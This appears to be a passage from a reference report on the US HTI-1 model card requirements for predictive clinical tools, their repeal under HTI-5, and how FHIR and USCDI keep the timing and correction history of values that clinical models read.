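The rule broadly defines a predictive tool as one that learns relationships from training data and uses them to produce a prediction, classification or recommendation. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) gives examples ranging from APACHE IV, an established score for intensive care patients, to large language models. The definition excludes simulations whose parameters a person chooses. That exclusion would not cover Epic's Curiosity, which simulates patients' futures using probabilities it learned from records. An alert for fever with low blood pressure whose criteria a hospital wrote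 itself falls under a shorter list of attributes, because it learns nothing from data.

The duty applies only to tools that the vendor supplies as part of its certified software, as Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains. It covers Epic's sepsis model but not Stanford's DEPLOYR models or Madison's opioid screener. For a hospital's own models, the vendor had to provide fields where staff could record the same facts, but staff could leave them empty.

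The regulation, which ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2024) reproduces for vendors, has 31 attributes for predictive tools, in nine groups.

| Group | Attributes | Examples | Attributes the vendor may mark as unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details and output | 4 | Developer, source of funding | 0 |
| Purpose | 4 | Intended patients and users | 0 |
| Cautions | 2 | Known risks, unsuitable uses | 0 |
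| Development and inputs | 4 | Who was in the training data | 0 |
| Fairness in development | 2 | Steps taken to reduce bias | 0 |
| External validation | 4 | Where and by whom | 4 |
| Performance | 5 | Accuracy on internal and external data | 3 |
| Monitoring | 4 | How often, and results on local data | 2 |
| Updates | 2 | Schedule for updating and correcting the model | 2 |

As the last column shows, a vendor had to report accuracy on data from the same source as the training data, but could mark everything about testing elsewhere as unavailable. Epic's first sepsis model was far less accurate at Michigan than Epic's own documents reported. If the rule had existed then, a card with Epic's figures and external tests marked as unavailable would have met it. That entry would still have been useful, because a hospital committee could have asked why nobody had tested the model elsewhere.

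The section on inputs was also limited. Vendors had to disclose whether a model used characteristics such as age, sex, race and language, because ONC was concerned about bias, but they did not have to list the other inputs. A complete card could therefore omit that a sepsis score used antibiotic orders, which made the first model look more accurate than it was. No attribute specifically covered how the training data defined the outcome, the point on which Epic and Michigan disagreed.

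Vendors also had to analyse and reduce each tool's risks, publish a summary of how they did so, and keep the attributes up to date. Testing laboratories and certification bodies authorised by ONC checked that the software could display the attributes and that the vendor had documented its risk management. They did not run the models on patient data, and the rule set no minimum accuracy.

### The repeal

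ONC proposed a second rule, HTI-5, in December 2025. ONC's fact sheet, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, states that the rule would "fully remove" the model card requirements. ONC released the final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), on October 26, 2026, and it appeared in the Federal Register two days later. The Government Accountability Office's *Department of Health and Human Services* gives an effective date of December 28, with a few provisions following on January 1, 2027.

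The final rule removes the AI duties, as proposed. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) lists three that end: displaying the source attributes, managing the risks of each predictive tool, and regularly reviewing both. *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) dates these changes to December 28, so the duties are still in force in early December and will have lasted almost two years when they end.

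ONC proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria but removed only 14. It revised seven, including the one for decision support.

Vendors may keep publishing model cards. Oracle already lets users of its electronic health record system read one for each of its own models, and a company that has already written the cards may find it easy to keep them. But vendors will no longer have to correct the cards when a model changes, and an outdated card could mislead a hospital more than a missing one.

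### Who the cards were for

In its proposal, ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. In the final rule, it argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety falls under the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal rule against discrimination in health care.

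Most commenters opposed the change. Some replied that doctors on wards were never the main readers of model cards. Hospital staff who choose, buy and monitor software need to know which patients a model learned from, and they may need to read the card only once. If so, how often clinicians open a card is a poor measure of its value, because a committee that reads one card and rejects an unsuitable model affects every patient the model would have scored.

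Vendors gain from the change because they no longer have to build the screens and keep them current. The EHR Association (2026), their trade group, said it was pleased that ONC had adopted several of its recommendations, but its statement does not mention model cards. HHS estimates the savings from the whole rule at $1.55 billion, the present value of $108.1 million a year forever, discounted at 7% (108.1/0.07 ≈ 1,544). This estimate covers all 21 changed criteria, so the model cards account for only part of it.

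According to Gayed (2026) in *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34*, an investment newsletter that recommends Oracle's shares, ONC also objected that the cards burdened a relatively small group of developers. But Epic and Oracle Health alone supply most acute care hospitals, so requiring the cards from just those two companies covered most of the places where patients encounter these models.

The strongest objection comes from ONC's own reasoning elsewhere in the rule. ONC had planned to remove all 13 privacy and security criteria but kept them after hospitals and doctors protested. Small and rural providers were the most worried because they have the least power to get such features written into a contract. Gayed defends the different treatment by arguing that buyers cannot easily check security themselves, but they cannot easily check a model's training data either. A small hospital could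 at least see whether its software logs who opened a chart, whereas only the vendor knows which patients it excluded when it trained a model.

ONC's position is stronger on the performance figures. Epic's revised sepsis model needed very different alert thresholds at Michigan and Emory, so figures from one hospital are a poor guide to performance at another. A silent trial on local patients gives better figures. For a hospital with enough staff and cases to run one, the valuable parts of the card were those a trial can't reveal, such as unsuitable uses and plans for updates. A hospital too small to run a trial loses more without the card.

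FDA review of medical devices and the rule against discrimination, the two federal safeguards that ONC names, do not replace the cards. Nonalgorithmic points out that many decision-support tools in the record fall outside FDA review. The rule against discrimination concerns whether a tool treats groups of patients unfairly, so a sepsis model that misses two-thirds of cases in every group could satisfy it.

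As evidence for outside checks, Nonalgorithmic cites WISeR, a Medicare pilot in which companies use AI to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In its first three months, Medicare sent compliance demands to four of the six companies. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and human reviewers raised the share to 84%, approving 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not. Model cards would not have revealed this, since they covered tools in certified health records and contained no reversal rates. The case supports Nonalgorithmic's recommendation to keep records of what staff do with a model's output better than it supports outside checks. Nonalgorithmic also advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts and to require them again with every update.

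### What vendors disclosed before they had to

The best-known study of vendors' documents predates HTI-1. In *Assessment of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines by Commonly Used Clinical Prediction Models From a Single Vendor* (2022), Lu, Callahan and colleagues at Stanford compared Epic's documents for 12 of its models with the items that 15 published guidelines ask developers to report. The guidelines together ask for over 200 items, and the documents typically contained fewer than half of them. HTI-1 lists only 31, so a low score does not mean that Epic withheld most of what a buyer needs. However, the documents did not reliably include the results of external tests, which HTI-1 also let vendors mark as unavailable.

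Repeating the study on the cards from 2025 and 2026 would show whether the requirement improved disclosure and how many vendors left fields blank. ONC's point about clinicians' use of the cards is not evidence on either question. Hospitals that want the information later would benefit from saving the current cards before vendors change or withdraw them.

### What the standards record about a value

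HTI-1's attributes describe a model in general, so a nurse could not learn from even a complete card whether today's score used a blood pressure from this morning or last night. The time of the reading has to come with the value.

FHIR has a resource for this purpose called Provenance. It is a separate item that points to another item, such as a blood pressure. Three parts are compulsory:

- the target, which is the item it describes
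- the time at which somebody or some system recorded the activity
- at least one agent, meaning a person, organisation or device that took part

Optional fields record when the activity happened, what kind of activity it was, and which entities it used, such as an earlier version of the same value. If all of them are filled in, a chain of Provenance resources could describe every step from a monitor to a model.

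American certification requires much less provenance data. The United States Core Data for Interoperability (USCDI) is the national list of data that certified software must be able to exchange. HTI-1 made version 3 the baseline from January 1, 2026. Version 3 has two provenance elements, the author's time stamp and the author's organisation. Version 5 adds the author and the author's role, but certification does not require version 5. ONC (later ASTP/ONC) proposed moving the baseline to version 4 in HTI-2, then withdrew the parts of that rule it had not finalised.

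The FHIR profile that American vendors follow also distinguishes the data's author from its transmitter, the organisation that sent it. It does not require vendors to describe any conversions the data went through.

### A corrected blood pressure

The blood pressure that was entered late, described at the start of this reference, shows how much of a value's history is kept. A nurse measured a systolic pressure of 84 at 08:10 on Tuesday, entered it at 11:40 and corrected it to 88 at 15:00. A model ran at noon and read 84.

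FHIR represents the reading as an Observation. The standard format for vital signs requires a time of measurement, here 08:10. The optional "issued" field holds the time when this version became available to staff. If the software used everything FHIR offers, it would keep two versions. The first would hold 84, with a Provenance time of 11:40, and the second would hold 88, with a Provenance time of 15:00 and a link to the first. A researcher could then rebuild the noon prediction exactly.

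FHIR does not oblige a server to keep old versions. The table shows what remains if the server returns only the latest version.

| Fact | Where FHIR can hold it | What a researcher finds later |
|---|---|---|
| The nurse measured at 08:10 | Time of measurement | 08:10, if the nurse entered it correctly |
| She typed it in at 11:40 | Provenance time | 11:40 or 15:00, depending on the software |
| A model could read it from 11:40 | "Issued" time, approximately | Often blank, or 15:00 |
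| The first value was 84 | An earlier version | Nothing |
| This hospital entered it | Provenance agent | The hospital, and perhaps the nurse |

Of the three times, the event time is preserved most reliably. Some systems keep the entry time only until the first correction. Overwriting a reading causes an error in training data whether the software replaces the entry time or keeps it. Suppose a reading entered at 11:40 is corrected to 88 at 15:00. If the software replaces 11:40 with 15:00, a training set for noon omits the reading, although the live model used it. If the software keeps 11:40 but overwrites the value, the training set contains 88, which nobody had entered by noon. Both rows meet the requirement for an author's time stamp.

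A single field could not hold the time a value becomes available to every model, because a model that reads the warehouse gets each value later than one that reads Chronicles. The "issued" time is roughly right for a model on Chronicles but wrong for one on the warehouse. Only the software that fetches a value can record when it did so, so DEPLOYR fills a gap in the standards by saving each model's inputs.

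Some detail disappears when software converts the record's own entries to FHIR. A hospital that records blood pressure under ten variables may map several of them to one standard code. FHIR has optional fields for the body site, method and device, and whoever builds the mapping decides whether to fill them. If they stay blank, the data an outside model receives doesn't distinguish a cuff reading from one taken through a line in an artery.

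### A potassium result from another hospital

Laboratory results have more reliable timestamps because machines supply most of them. In the previous section's example, a nurse drew a potassium sample at 06:00 and the result was ready at 07:10. FHIR can hold both times, and the laboratory's software doesn't have to estimate either. A status field shows whether the result is preliminary, final or corrected.

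Information about a test result can still be lost in three ways. The final result may replace a preliminary one. Converting the hospital's own code for the test to a national one may group tests that the laboratory distinguished. A comment that the sample's red cells had burst, which falsely raises potassium, may be in a free-text note that a model does not use.

Suppose another hospital ran the test, and the result reached the local record at 09:30. The author's time stamp would still correctly show 07:10, when the laboratory produced the result, but a local model running at 08:00 could not have read the result. A researcher who treats the author's time stamp as the time of availability therefore places the result in the training data 2 hours and 20 minutes too early. This matters at hospitals such as Stanford, where many patients have records from elsewhere.

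Researchers can use the author's organisation to identify values that came from another hospital. For those values, they need the time of arrival instead, which they have to find in the local system's logs because USCDI does not include it.

Provenance also describes values one at a time, so it can't show what a query left out. When Michigan's live query cut off long medication lists, every drug that remained could have had a complete Provenance resource, with the right author and time, but the model's input held no trace of the missing drugs. Nothing requires a model's software to record that it averaged a set of readings or sorted a heart rate into one of five groups. FHIR could describe these steps, but a team would have to write the records itself.

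Published measurements of how complete Provenance is in real hospital records are hard to find. A hospital can measure this itself by requesting one ward's vital signs for a day through FHIR, then counting how many have a Provenance resource, how many have an "issued" time, and how many have an entry time identical to the measurement time. If many hand-charted values have identical times, that would suggest the software copies one time into both fields, since nurses take at least a few minutes to chart by hand. Staff could then correct a test patient's reading and see which values and times remain in the record.

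### No duty to state latency

The 31 attributes do not include the delay between an entry in the record and its use by a model. A vendor could mention this delay under known limitations, and a careful one might describe it when explaining how it manages data. But a vendor could fill in every attribute without disclosing how old its inputs were or how often its model ran. HTI-1 did require software to let hospital staff add their own attributes, so a hospital could record a delay it had measured itself.

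The certification rules for FHIR connections do not set a maximum delay either. The closest federal deadline is in a Medicare measure that requires hospitals to give patients online access to new information within 36 hours. That is useful to a patient checking a test result at home, but it would allow a model that predicts patient deterioration to run on data 36 hours old. The information blocking rules, which forbid vendors and hospitals from unreasonably obstructing access to records, set no specific time limit for delivering a model's inputs. HTI-5 leaves these rules unchanged, and ONC deferred a decision on its proposed amendments.

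ONC describes HTI-5 as clearing the way for new requirements built on FHIR. ONC wants future connections to do more than read data and to cover more kinds of data, which could make it easier for an outside model to write its score into the record. It also mentions the Model Context Protocol, which AI agents use to connect to outside software. Requirements to report the age of data or to keep earlier versions of a value would fit these plans, but neither is among the stated priorities.

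A hospital has to get a latency figure by contract until a rule requires one. An average is a poor figure to ask for because it can hide long delays. If 99% of a model's inputs arrive in three minutes and the other 1%, during breakdowns, take ten hours, the average is only about nine minutes. A better contract term sets a limit, such as 15 minutes, and requires the vendor to report the share of inputs that exceed it, by type of data. In this example the vendor would have to report 1%, and the hospital could ask which patients were affected.
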